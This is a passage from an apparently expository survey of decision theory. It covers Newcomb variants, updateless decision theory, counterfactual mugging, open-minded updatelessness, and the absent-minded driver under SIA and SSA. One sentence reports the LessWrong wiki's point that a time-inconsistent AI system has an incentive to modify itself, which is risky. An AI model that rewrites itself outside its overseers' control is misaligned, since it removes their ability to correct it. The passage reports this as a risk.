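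SCDT also loses the 60 dollars if the box opens right after the exchange. If the box opens one step later, SCDT counts the exchange as evidence. It then values keeping the box at 0 and exchanging it at −60, so it keeps the box.

Schwarz replied that an undecided agent should not exchange boxes if the predictor can't foresee how its indecision will end. He agreed that the agent has to exchange if the predictor can foresee this, and called that case worrying. Gallow himself argued that causal theorists can avoid some of the apparent trouble with a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one.

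In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe two scenarios in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money. In the first, as Neal recounts it, a seller offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put 3 dollars in every box it expected the buyer not to take. At least one box therefore contains 3 dollars, so the buyer must think one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain the money. A causal agent values that box at 1.50 dollars or more and buys it. But the box it buys contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly. If that happens a quarter of the time, the box contains 0.75 dollars on average, and the buyer loses an average of 0.25 dollars.

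The second scenario extends the first to a Dutch book spread over time, a series of transactions that together guarantee a loss. One way to do this is to let the buyer pay 0.20 the day before the sale to stay away from it. An agent that treats its future purchase as evidence expects to lose 0.25 on it, so it pays. It is then certain to lose 0.20, although it could have lost nothing by going to the sale and not buying.

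Whether a causal agent can be exploited this way depends on how it values its own future choices. SCDT already treats tomorrow's purchase as an intervention when it decides today, so it expects to gain at least 0.50 and doesn't pay the 0.20. It then goes to the sale and buys a box, so it loses money on average but not with certainty.

### The verdicts in the 2015 paper

Everitt and colleagues compare the three theories on five problems. In the sequential kitten problem, SCDT assigns −4 to seeing the doctor, −4.4 to skipping the doctor and petting the kitten, and −5 to skipping the doctor and refusing the kitten. An agent following SCDT therefore sees the doctor, though it would pet a kitten if it met one.

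| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | refuse, one box | refuse, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | refuse | refuse | pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | see the doctor, refuse | skip the doctor, refuse | see the doctor, pet |

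Everitt and colleagues rank the theories by how much utility they win, which puts the evidential theories ahead in all three Newcomb problems and SCDT ahead in both kitten problems. For example, the SCDT agent ends up with 700,000 with the contract, while the evidential agents average 990,000 without it.

The last row is less clear because the payoff depends on whether the agent's choice reflects its health. Suppose half of the agents following each theory are infected, and all of them act as their theory prescribes, infected or not. SAEDT and SCDT agents then pay the doctor 4 each and stay well. SPEDT agents expect −3.55 from staying away, but half of them lose 10, so they average −5.

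## Choosing the whole policy before any observation (2009 onwards)

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the box before choosing, the plan to look and then take one box has a value of 990,000 under SPEDT, but the agent would not follow that plan after opening the box.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the ex ante optimal policy, which is the one with the highest expected payoff judged from before any observation. It then does whatever that policy prescribes for the history it is in. If the policy is to look and take one box, the agent takes only the opaque box even on the rare occasion when it sees that the box is empty.

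### The first version

The programmer Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He describes an agent as a program S that takes an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S with input X receives Y. So does every program that runs a logically equivalent copy of S on X, such as a predictor's simulation of the agent. Dai also treats the physical world as a program that runs S.

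The agent has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they might run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of returning Y on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

Here E is one way all the programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent were to return Y on X. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and leaves how it works as an open problem.

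The input X corresponds to the history h, but the agent doesn't use it to rule out any programs, so programs that never call S with input X keep their full weight. In most problems these programs don't affect the agent's choice, because the output on X doesn't affect them.

Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. If the first ball is red, the probability the agent states next affects its score only in the runs that begin with a red ball. In those runs, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so stating 4/9 gives the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Updating by Bayes' rule gives the same figure.

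### The 2010 correction

The first version can fail when copies of a program need to do different things. Suppose one copy receives the input 1 and the other the input 2, and they win a prize only if one picks A and the other picks B. The copy with input 1 evaluates what would follow if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which the output on input 1 doesn't determine. If the agent expects its two outputs to match, A and B both seem worthless, and a fixed rule for breaking ties makes both copies pick the same one. Raising the prize for one of the winning combinations removes the tie, but the first copy still has no reason to think that picking A would make the other pick B.

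Dai's correction, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), compares whole maps from inputs to outputs. This example has four maps, two of which win. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same map, and each then gives the output that the map assigns to its own input. The method relies on the copies having the same code and preferences.

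In McAllister's statement of this version, called UDT1.1, M gives the probability of E if the agent were to implement a given map. Since a map from inputs to outputs is a policy, the rule becomes

π* = argmax_π Σ_E M(π, E) · U(E),

and after history h the agent takes the action π*(h).

The agent never changes its mind because the history doesn't appear in the sum. It would maximise the same sum at every history and get the same policy, provided it always breaks ties in the same way.

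Any agent that fixes a policy at the start and never reconsiders it is consistent in this way, however bad the policy is, so consistency alone is a weak argument for the theory.

The rule also leaves open whether M should condition on the policy or intervene on it. In the one-step kitten problem, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so choosing a policy in advance makes no difference. Whether it pets the kitten depends on whether M treats petting as evidence of infection. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that updateless theory had so far "eluded explicit formalization". McAllister's version specifies everything except M. Functional decision theory, a later relative, has a similar gap.

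### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009), slightly predates the theory. A trustworthy predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent has to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

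Nesov has the agent learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so it can't sign a contract before the toss that would fine it for refusing. He adds that Omega will never return and that the coin is deterministic, which rules out a parallel world in which the agent collects the prize.

Suppose Omega's predictions are wrong with probability 0.01. Judged before the toss, the two policies are worth

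pay on tails: 0.5 × 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,900

refuse on tails: 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50.

The updateless agent therefore pays. With a perfect predictor, the expected value is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, as in Nesov's calculation. Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor's error rate is below 0.495.

SAEDT, SPEDT and SCDT agents all refuse to pay, because once they know that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. Paying may be good evidence that Omega expected the agent to pay, but on tails that no longer affects the payoff. The LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. It adds that an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

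An updateless agent resembles the resolute agent that keeps to its plan after its preferences have shifted. But a resolute agent must already have made a plan, while an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made, even if it had no chance to make one, as in Nesov's problem.

### When updating makes no difference

Paul Christiano wrote, in his comments on the forum post by IAFF-User-111, that updateless and evidential decision theory agree when the agent's behaviour after observing X affects only what happens after X.

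If this holds, the expected payoff of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation. The term for observation X is the probability of X times the expected payoff, given X, of the action the policy prescribes. The best policy maximises each term separately, and multiplying by the probability of X doesn't change which action is best, so an agent that updates on X chooses the same action as the best policy. The urn satisfies the condition, but counterfactual mugging doesn't, because the action prescribed for tails also determines the payoff on heads. Christiano noted that forgetfulness can break the condition too.

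### Why SPEDT refuses before the coin falls

A calculation shows that SPEDT is not updateless even before the first percept arrives, although it evaluates a whole policy at the start.

Let the hidden state consist of the coin and the agent's disposition, which is either to pay or to refuse. The coin is fair, the two dispositions are equally likely, and the coin and the disposition are independent. Omega misjudges the disposition with probability 0.01. The agent acts on its disposition, except for slips too rare to affect the figures. It acts only after tails, when it either pays or refuses.

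SPEDT conditions on the event that the actual history agrees with the policy. Every history with heads agrees with the policy of paying on tails, because it contains no action that could conflict with the policy. These histories have a total probability of 0.5, and histories in which the coin lands tails and the agent pays have a total probability of 0.25. Given agreement, the probability of heads is therefore 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3.

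Conditioning on agreement says nothing about the disposition of an agent that sees heads, so Omega still has an even chance of having predicted payment. Heads is then worth 5,000 on average under either policy, and the values are

pay on tails: (2/3) × 5,000 − (1/3) × 100 = 3,300

refuse on tails: (2/3) × 5,000 ≈ 3,333.

The SPEDT agent prefers to refuse even before the toss, when an updateless agent values paying at 4,850 more than refusing. It also comes to assign heads a probability of 2/3, although the coin is fair. As in the doctor example, adding empty actions changes the figures. With two equally likely empty actions after heads, the probability of heads returns to one half, but the agent still refuses.

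| What the agent conditions on | Probability of heads | Pay on tails | Refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the policy, no action after heads | 2/3 | 3,300 | 3,333 |
| Agreement with the policy, two empty actions after heads | 1/2 | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| The policy itself | 1/2 | 4,900 | 50 |

In the last row, the policy is itself a variable in the model, and the agent conditions on its value. The probability of heads then stays at one half, and the probability that Omega predicted payment is 0.99 if the policy is to pay. The disposition already serves as such a variable in this example, but SPEDT can't use it because it conditions only on actions. IAFF-User-111's model has the required form, since it gives a probability for each course of events given a policy.

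Adding the variable makes paying look better at the start, but the agent still won't pay if it conditions on tails when the coin lands. Paying is then worth −100, so the plan is again time-inconsistent. To pay, the agent must also keep judging policies from its standpoint before the toss.

### Acting on a prior the agent no longer believes

A reader raised the most obvious objection in the comments on Nesov's post, asking why an agent should use its old prior when it has better information. The figure of 4,900 depends on a 50% chance of heads, but the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

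*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), by Abram Demski, strengthens this worry by repeating the request. Omega returns a week after the agent has paid and asks for another 100 dollars, based on the same toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so the calculation again favors paying. If Omega returns every week, an agent that follows this reasoning loses 5,200 dollars a year because of a coin it already knows landed tails.

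One reply in the discussion of Nesov's post is that an agent that saw heads and got nothing would wish it were the kind that pays. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the agent should want to be that kind, which means paying when tails comes up. Causal theorists can accept all but the last step, because they already distinguish the best disposition from the best act in Newcomb's problem and can do the same here.

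*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) replies instead that the agent should regard its decision as affecting both the heads world and the tails world, and give them equal weight even after learning that it is in the tails world. This answers the objection only for someone willing to care about a world that the coin has ruled out.

In a symmetric version of the problem, Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that always pays gains 9,900 on either side and one that always refuses gets nothing, so the advantage of paying no longer depends on the prior probability of heads. A causal agent still refuses, because its payment can't change what it would have done on the other side. An evidential agent might pay, if it takes paying on heads as a sign that it would have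 paid on tails. Causal theorists reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that given Omega's prediction, each payer would have been 100 dollars better off by refusing.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the verdicts seem absurd because people present them as decision theory. It proposes describing the payment as something like cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this gives the same recommendations. An objector can then grant that refusing is better for the agent's present self, and ask only how much the agent owes its earlier self.

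### Which prior?

Even someone who accepts these replies needs to say which prior the agent should use. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, which gives 10,000 dollars to any agent that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose both predictors are perfect, and the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega has an expected value of 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and refusing has an expected value of 10,000 × p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

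Other readers replied that an agent facing Omega needn't worry about No-mega, since Omega plainly exists and No-mega probably doesn't. But this reply relies on the agent having met Omega, a fact that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use. A better reply was that a third predictor, which rewards agents that would have paid, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. That works only if the agent's prior gives them about equal probability, so an updateless agent's decision can depend on the prior probabilities of predictors it has never met.

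The prior could come from whoever builds the agent. A comment under Dai's 2009 post describes a creator with enough time to write a table of the best output for every input, and an agent that returns whatever that table would contain. The creator's beliefs at the time of coding then serve as the prior. If one of those beliefs is mistaken, it can keep affecting the agent's decisions even after the agent has learned that it is false. This happens only in problems that violate Christiano's condition, because in other problems the agent acts as if it had updated.

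Mathematical facts are harder for an updateless agent to handle than coin flips. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π, paying if it is even and asking for money if it is odd. An updateless agent that has calculated the digit has to ignore the answer and use the probability it gave to an odd digit before calculating. But comparing policies also requires calculation, so the agent needs a way to separate the results it may use from those it must ignore.

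Demski took up this difficulty in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). He wrote that updateless theory needs a fixed prior, whereas logical induction, the best account of uncertainty about mathematics, describes how beliefs should change as one thinks longer. Logical induction has no natural point at which to fix those beliefs. Demski had tried hard to turn such uncertainty into a fixed prior, and concluded that the approach was probably doomed. He preferred to ask how an agent could learn updateless behaviour, but had no working method.

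### The cost of the search

The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two percepts, an agent that acts ten times has 349,525 histories at which it might have to act, and therefore 2 to the power of 349,525 policies, a number with more than 105,000 digits. Backward induction would need to calculate only two values at each history, or 699,050 in all. However, backward induction chooses the action at each history separately, and updateless theory differs from ordinary planning exactly when the actions cannot be chosen separately.

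Dai presented his search through every option as a simplification and expected a real agent to do something cleverer. For the urn, he suggested generating random policies, calculating the average score of each, and keeping the best. This can work when many policies are nearly optimal. It doesn't help much with estimating M, which may involve predicting what another program will do. Dai also proposed that by default the agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, since it can't rule out that they all exist.

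Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, doubts that anyone will find a practical version soon, because a proper treatment seems to require much of computational complexity theory. According to Wyeth, the best current proposals are supposed to outperform every polynomial-time rule of thumb (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but they take exponential time themselves. Wyeth finds the infra-Bayesian approach, which avoids assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, more promising.

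### Partial and open-minded updatelessness

An agent can reduce its dependence on an early prior by becoming updateless later. It updates as usual until a chosen moment, and from then on evaluates policies using the beliefs it held at that moment. If it makes the change just after Nesov's coin lands tails, it keeps its 100 dollars this time and pays in any similar deal that starts afterwards. However, it gets nothing from predictors that judged it by its earlier behaviour.

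Competition may push agents to make the change early. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. An agent that commits first can force others to give way, so it may commit before it has thought of every important possibility. It then has no prior probability for the ones it missed.

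In their example, a predictor foresees how Alice will respond, then moves first by either swerving or daring. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare whatever it does, so always daring seems to be her best policy. She then sees the predictor dare, and for the first time considers that some predictors might be crazy and always dare.

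A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and dares. Macé and colleagues recommend an open-minded agent, which asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of crazy predictors. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then follows the one that is best by that prior. If p is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if p is above 0.1. For example, if she considers both types equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

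The open-minded agent still doesn't update on what it sees. With p at 0.05, daring has an expected value of −0.5, and Alice dares. A normal predictor that foresaw this would have swerved, so her own model implies that she is facing a crazy one and is about to lose 10. Open-mindedness fixes a prior that left something out, but the objection that the agent ignores known facts still applies.

It also lets opponents exploit the agent. If Alice would give the crazy type a probability above 0.1, a normal predictor can dare in order to make her consider that type. She then swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent whose awareness grows can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define an agent that keeps its old policy whenever changing the policy would make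 the agent exploitable. This agent always dares, which has an expected value of −5 by the revised prior when the two types are equally likely. They prefer the agent that an opponent can sometimes exploit, because they think the other loses too much by avoiding exploitation.

Their proposal takes the revised prior as given. One rule they consider keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when a new one appears. This rule doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be, and Macé and colleagues cite arguments that it can fail even for the old possibilities, because becoming aware of something can itself be evidence about them.

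## Agents that forget (1997 to 2018)

All the value functions above take the history as given, so they assume that the agent remembers everything it has done and seen. An agent that forgets may have to choose without knowing which history it is in, or how often it has already faced the same choice. A plan that was best at the start can then look wrong when the agent has to carry it out, even though its preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing unexpected.

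### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

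A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each intersection. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3.

Random choice helps here only because the driver can face the same situation twice without knowing it, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. They repeat a 1957 proof by Isbell that without absentmindedness, some deterministic plan is at least as good as any random one. In that case, the value of a plan depends linearly on each action's probability, so the agent can move all the probability to the best action without lowering that value.

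Suppose the driver has settled on p = 2/3 and now reaches an intersection. In 30 such trips he would reach the first intersection 30 times and the second about 20 times, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he can choose a new p for this intersection and any later one, its value is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4(1 − p) + p).

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He therefore wants to exit more often than he intended, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. If he reasons this way, he will already exit more often at the first intersection, and a driver who uses p = 1/3 throughout earns only 1 on average.

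If the driver can't choose at random, his reasoning is circular. The best plan he can make in the bar is to continue. When he reaches an exit with that plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. But if his plan is to leave, he can't have passed an earlier exit, so he must be at the first one, where leaving is the worst choice.

A driver who reconsiders like this has only one plan he won't want to revise, to continue with probability 4/9. From the bar, he values that plan at 32/27, or about 1.19.

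### Two rules for working out where one is

The driver's figure of 0.6 comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under this rule, the probability of being at a point is proportional to the expected number of times the agent passes it. The driver passes the first intersection once and the second p times on average, so he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p).

In the version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) that matters here, the agent discards every complete history in which it never makes its current observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then divides each history's probability equally among the points where it makes that observation. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, and that history contains one intersection. With probability p he meets both intersections, so each gets p/2. The probability that he is at the first intersection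 is therefore (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. For p = 2/3, this gives 2/3 instead of 0.6.

Piccione and Rubinstein define both rules and say they have no firm view about which is right. Other authors call SIA "thirding" and this version of SSA "double halving", after the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Sleeping Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3 and SSA gives it 1/2. The rules differ only when the agent can make the same observation more than once in one history.

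Piccione and Rubinstein point out that SSA can expose an agent to a kind of money pump. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can take a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. With SSA, she values the bet at $0.05 and accepts. But on tails she accepts twice, so she wins $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability, for an average loss of $0.45. With SIA, she refuses. Vincent Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), proved a general version for games in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. In such games, a causal agent that uses SIA always maximises its ex ante expected payoff, but one that uses SSA may not, because it gives too little weight to wakings in histories with many wakings.

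The case against SSA depends on Beauty treating each bet as separate. If she follows evidential decision theory and takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking, her expected value from accepting is 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45, so she refuses even though she uses SSA.

### What the driver controls

When Piccione and Rubinstein's driver reconsiders, he assumes that his new probability applies to the current intersection and any later one, but not to one he has already passed. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations when planning and when driving do differ, but that there is no paradox. They argued that the driver can determine only what he does at his current intersection.

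In causal theory, the driver takes his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed, here at p = 2/3. Suppose he also uses SIA, which gives probability 0.6 to being at the first intersection and 0.4 to being at the second. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first intersection, he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, or 2 on average, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

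In evidential theory, the driver's present choice is evidence of what he does at both intersections, including one he may have passed. With SSA, the two half shares of each longer trip again add up to its full probability, so the value of p at an intersection is 4p(1 − p) + p², and he again chooses p = 2/3.

The other two combinations give wrong answers. For each combination, the table shows the probability of continuing that a driver has no reason to change, and the bar shows the plan's value.

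| Rule for location | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.67 (worth 1.33) | 0.53 (worth 1.28) |
| SSA | 0.74 (worth 1.32) | 0.67 (worth 1.33) |

An evidential driver who uses SIA counts the long trips twice, once in his beliefs and once because his choice covers both intersections. A causal driver who uses SSA makes neither adjustment, so he gives the second intersection too little weight and continues too often.

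Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the paradox arises for thirders but not for halfers, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein thought it arose for both. Both claims can be right, because they concern different ways of reconsidering. If the driver holds his SSA belief fixed at 2/3 while he looks for a better p, he chooses p = 5/12. If he lets the belief change with p, as an evidential agent would, he stays with p = 2/3.

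SIA also has the odd consequence that a driver with the best plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 as soon as he reaches an intersection, which he knew he would reach. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Grove and Halpern with this observation. On the road, the driver would refuse an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip, though he would have considered it fair in the bar. An evidential driver with SSA values the trip at 4/3 in both places.

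Piccione and Rubinstein disputed the view that the driver controls only his present action. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should not treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also describe a driver who lets a computer program choose for him. After each calculation, he can keep the program or replace it for the rest of the trip with one that has a different fixed probability of continuing. If the original program continues with probability 2/3 and he assumes that he did not replace it earlier, he expects 1.6 from keeping it and 1.8 from replacing it with one that continues with probability 1/3.

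In this version the driver does cause his later behaviour. But the option to replace the program also gives him a crude form of memory, which changes the best plan. If he knew in the bar that he would have this option, he would do best to plan to replace the program with probability 1/4 at each intersection. His expected payoff would then be 1.375, compared with 4/3 without the option. His wish to replace the program is therefore not a failure to follow the best plan, because that plan no longer requires him to keep the program every time.

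An updateless driver maximises V(p) and ignores the fact that he has reached an intersection. In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why professional decision theorists had not arrived at that solution. The calculations above suggest that a driver who updates can also arrive at it if he combines the right beliefs with the right decision theory.

### Taylor's theorem

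Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) generalised the causal half of this result. Her environments have a starting state and a payoff for each state in which the process can end. In each state the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on the present observation, like the memoryless policies that Loch and Singh tested on grids. The policy may choose actions at random.

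Taylor proved that causal theory with SIA endorses every ex ante optimal policy. The theory endorses a policy if, after every observation, each action the policy might choose has the highest causal value. The agent calculates these values using SIA beliefs and assuming that it follows the policy at all other moments. Taylor assumes that the agent knows how the environment works and that the average number of steps before the process ends is finite.

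The proof looks at a very small change in the policy. After some observation o, the agent takes action a with slightly higher probability, ε, and action b with correspondingly lower probability. Write Q(s, a) for the expected payoff of taking a in state s and following the original policy afterwards, and N(s) for the expected number of visits to s. To first order, the change in the policy's value is

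ε · Σₛ N(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

where the sum covers the states in which the agent observes o. SIA gives each of these states a probability proportional to N(s). The sum is therefore a positive multiple of the difference between the causal values of a and b. If a had a higher causal value than b, and the policy sometimes chose b, the change would make the policy better. An optimal policy leaves no room for such an improvement.

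In the driver's case, the causal value of continuing exceeds that of exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The driver visits 1 + p intersections on average, and multiplying the difference by this number gives 4 − 6p, the slope of V. Causal theory can leave out the possibility that both of his choices change together, because when p changes by a small ε, that possibility affects the payoff only in proportion to ε².

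Taylor's framework also covers predictors that run a copy of the agent, provided the copy can't tell it is a copy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega could predict the agent's choice by asking a copy for the 100 dollars when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be the real one or the copy. Paying gains 10,000 dollars if it is the copy and costs 100 if it is real, so the expected value of paying is 4,950 dollars, the same as before the toss, and a causal agent that updates on the request pays.

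The copy has to care about the real agent's winnings, as in Neal's argument about simulated participants. Taylor noted that it was unclear how to extend the analysis to cases such as an agent that simulates its predictor. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) take up the general question. They start by observing that an agent in Newcomb's problem may have reason to think it is in the predictor's simulation.

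### Endorsed policies that are far from optimal

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. In comments under *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A plan to continue with probability p is then worth 1 − p + 2p². The best plan is to continue every time, which is worth 2.

Under causal theory with SIA, it is also rational to exit every time, which is worth 1. A driver with that plan knows he is at the first exit. He expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves now. Dai thought this was obviously crazy, since a driver who can do the arithmetic should keep driving.

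Causal theory endorses even the worst plan. The plan p = 1/4 is worth 0.875, less than any other. Under this plan, SIA puts the driver at the first exit with probability 0.8, so exiting is worth 0.8. Continuing is also worth 0.8 × (0.25 × 2) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so causal theory gives him no reason to change. This happens because the causal test depends only on the slope of the plan's value, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

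The causal values can also mislead about larger changes. With the original payoffs, a driver who always exits is certain that if he continued now, he would exit at the next intersection and get home, for a payoff of 4. But no plan he could have made in the bar is worth more than 4/3. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors, warns that these values approximate the effect of changing a strategy only when the change is small.

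### The evidential counterpart

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether the theorem also holds for evidential decision theory with SSA. Rachael Briggs had shown in 2010 that both pairings recommend ex ante optimal policies in a certain class of cases, and Oesterheld argued that the evidential result holds in all of Taylor's environments.

In his argument, the agent observes o and considers taking action a whenever it observes o, while keeping the rest of its policy. Suppose a history contains o at k points. SSA gives each point 1/k of the history's probability, and the agent's choice applies to all k points, so adding them up restores the history's full probability. The evidential value of a is therefore

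Σ P(history | policy with a after o) · U(history) / P(o),

where the sum covers the histories that contain o, and P(o) is the probability of observing o at least once. That probability doesn't depend on a, because the agent has to observe o before it can react to it. Nor can a affect histories without o. The agent therefore picks whatever response to o gives the whole policy its highest ex ante value, with its responses to other observations held fixed. An optimal policy must pass this test.

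The SSA probabilities cancel out of the calculation. Oesterheld agreed that splitting each history's probability and adding it up again makes no sense as mathematics. He kept the step because people usually expect evidential decision theory to include an agent's beliefs about where it is.

The evidential test is stricter than the causal one. In Dai's version of the driver there is only one observation, so the evidential agent chooses p directly and always continues. When there are several observations, it can still fail to coordinate its responses to them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a game that separates all three standards. In one situation, which can occur twice, the agent chooses L, C or R. In another it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for the sequence (L, R, X), 1 for (R, Y) and 0 otherwise.

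| Strategy | Ex ante value | Causal theory with SIA | Evidential theory with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | endorses | rejects |
| R, then Y | 1 | endorses | endorses |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | endorses | endorses |

An agent that always chooses C gains nothing by switching to L or R once, because it needs one of each. Only a change that affects both occasions helps. An agent that chooses R and Y would have to change its responses in both situations together to reach 1.25, but the evidential test covers changes in only one situation at a time. Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with the general result that every ex ante optimal strategy passes the evidential test, and that every strategy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one.

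The evidential result also requires the agent to treat its choice as evidence only about moments at which it makes the same observation. As Oesterheld mentions, Conitzer showed in 2015 that the result fails if the agent also sees a link between situations that differ only superficially.

Suppose Beauty wakes once on heads, in a room that is red or blue at random, and twice on tails, once in each colour. At each waking she can take a bet that wins 1 dollar on tails and loses 3 on heads. When she sees a red room, heads has probability 1/3 under SSA, because half of the heads histories contain no red room. If she treats her choice as evidence only about what she does in red rooms, accepting is worth (2/3) × 1 − (1/3) × 3 = −1/3, and she refuses. But colour is irrelevant to the bet, so she may well expect to make the same choice in a blue room. She would then win twice on tails, so accepting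 seems to be worth (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 3 = 1/3. Yet if she accepts every time, she loses 0.50 dollars on average, since she is equally likely to win 2 or lose 3.

The link between red and blue rooms is the same kind of evidence that leads an evidential agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. An evidential theorist who ignores the link to keep the result needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

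### One framework for three theories

Abram Demski had argued for some time that causal and evidential decision theory agree if one represents the decision problem carefully enough as a causal network. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he explains why he came to prefer Taylor's framework. His earlier arguments assumed that every action has a positive probability and that an agent is certain of what it observes.

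A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes conflicts with these assumptions. The small box holds 100 dollars. A perfect predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, and puts 1,000 dollars in the large box for the real agent only if the simulated agent leaves the small box behind. If the agent sees two full boxes and is certain that they are real, it can infer that it will take only the large one. Taking both then has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues avoided this difficulty by requiring the predictor to make errors.

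In Taylor's framework the agent can instead doubt what it sees. If its policy is to take only the large box, the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is real, taking both boxes would gain it 100 dollars. If it is simulated, taking both would mean that the real agent finds the large box empty and leaves with 100 dollars instead of 1,000. Taking both boxes therefore loses 400 dollars on average, so the agent takes only the large box.

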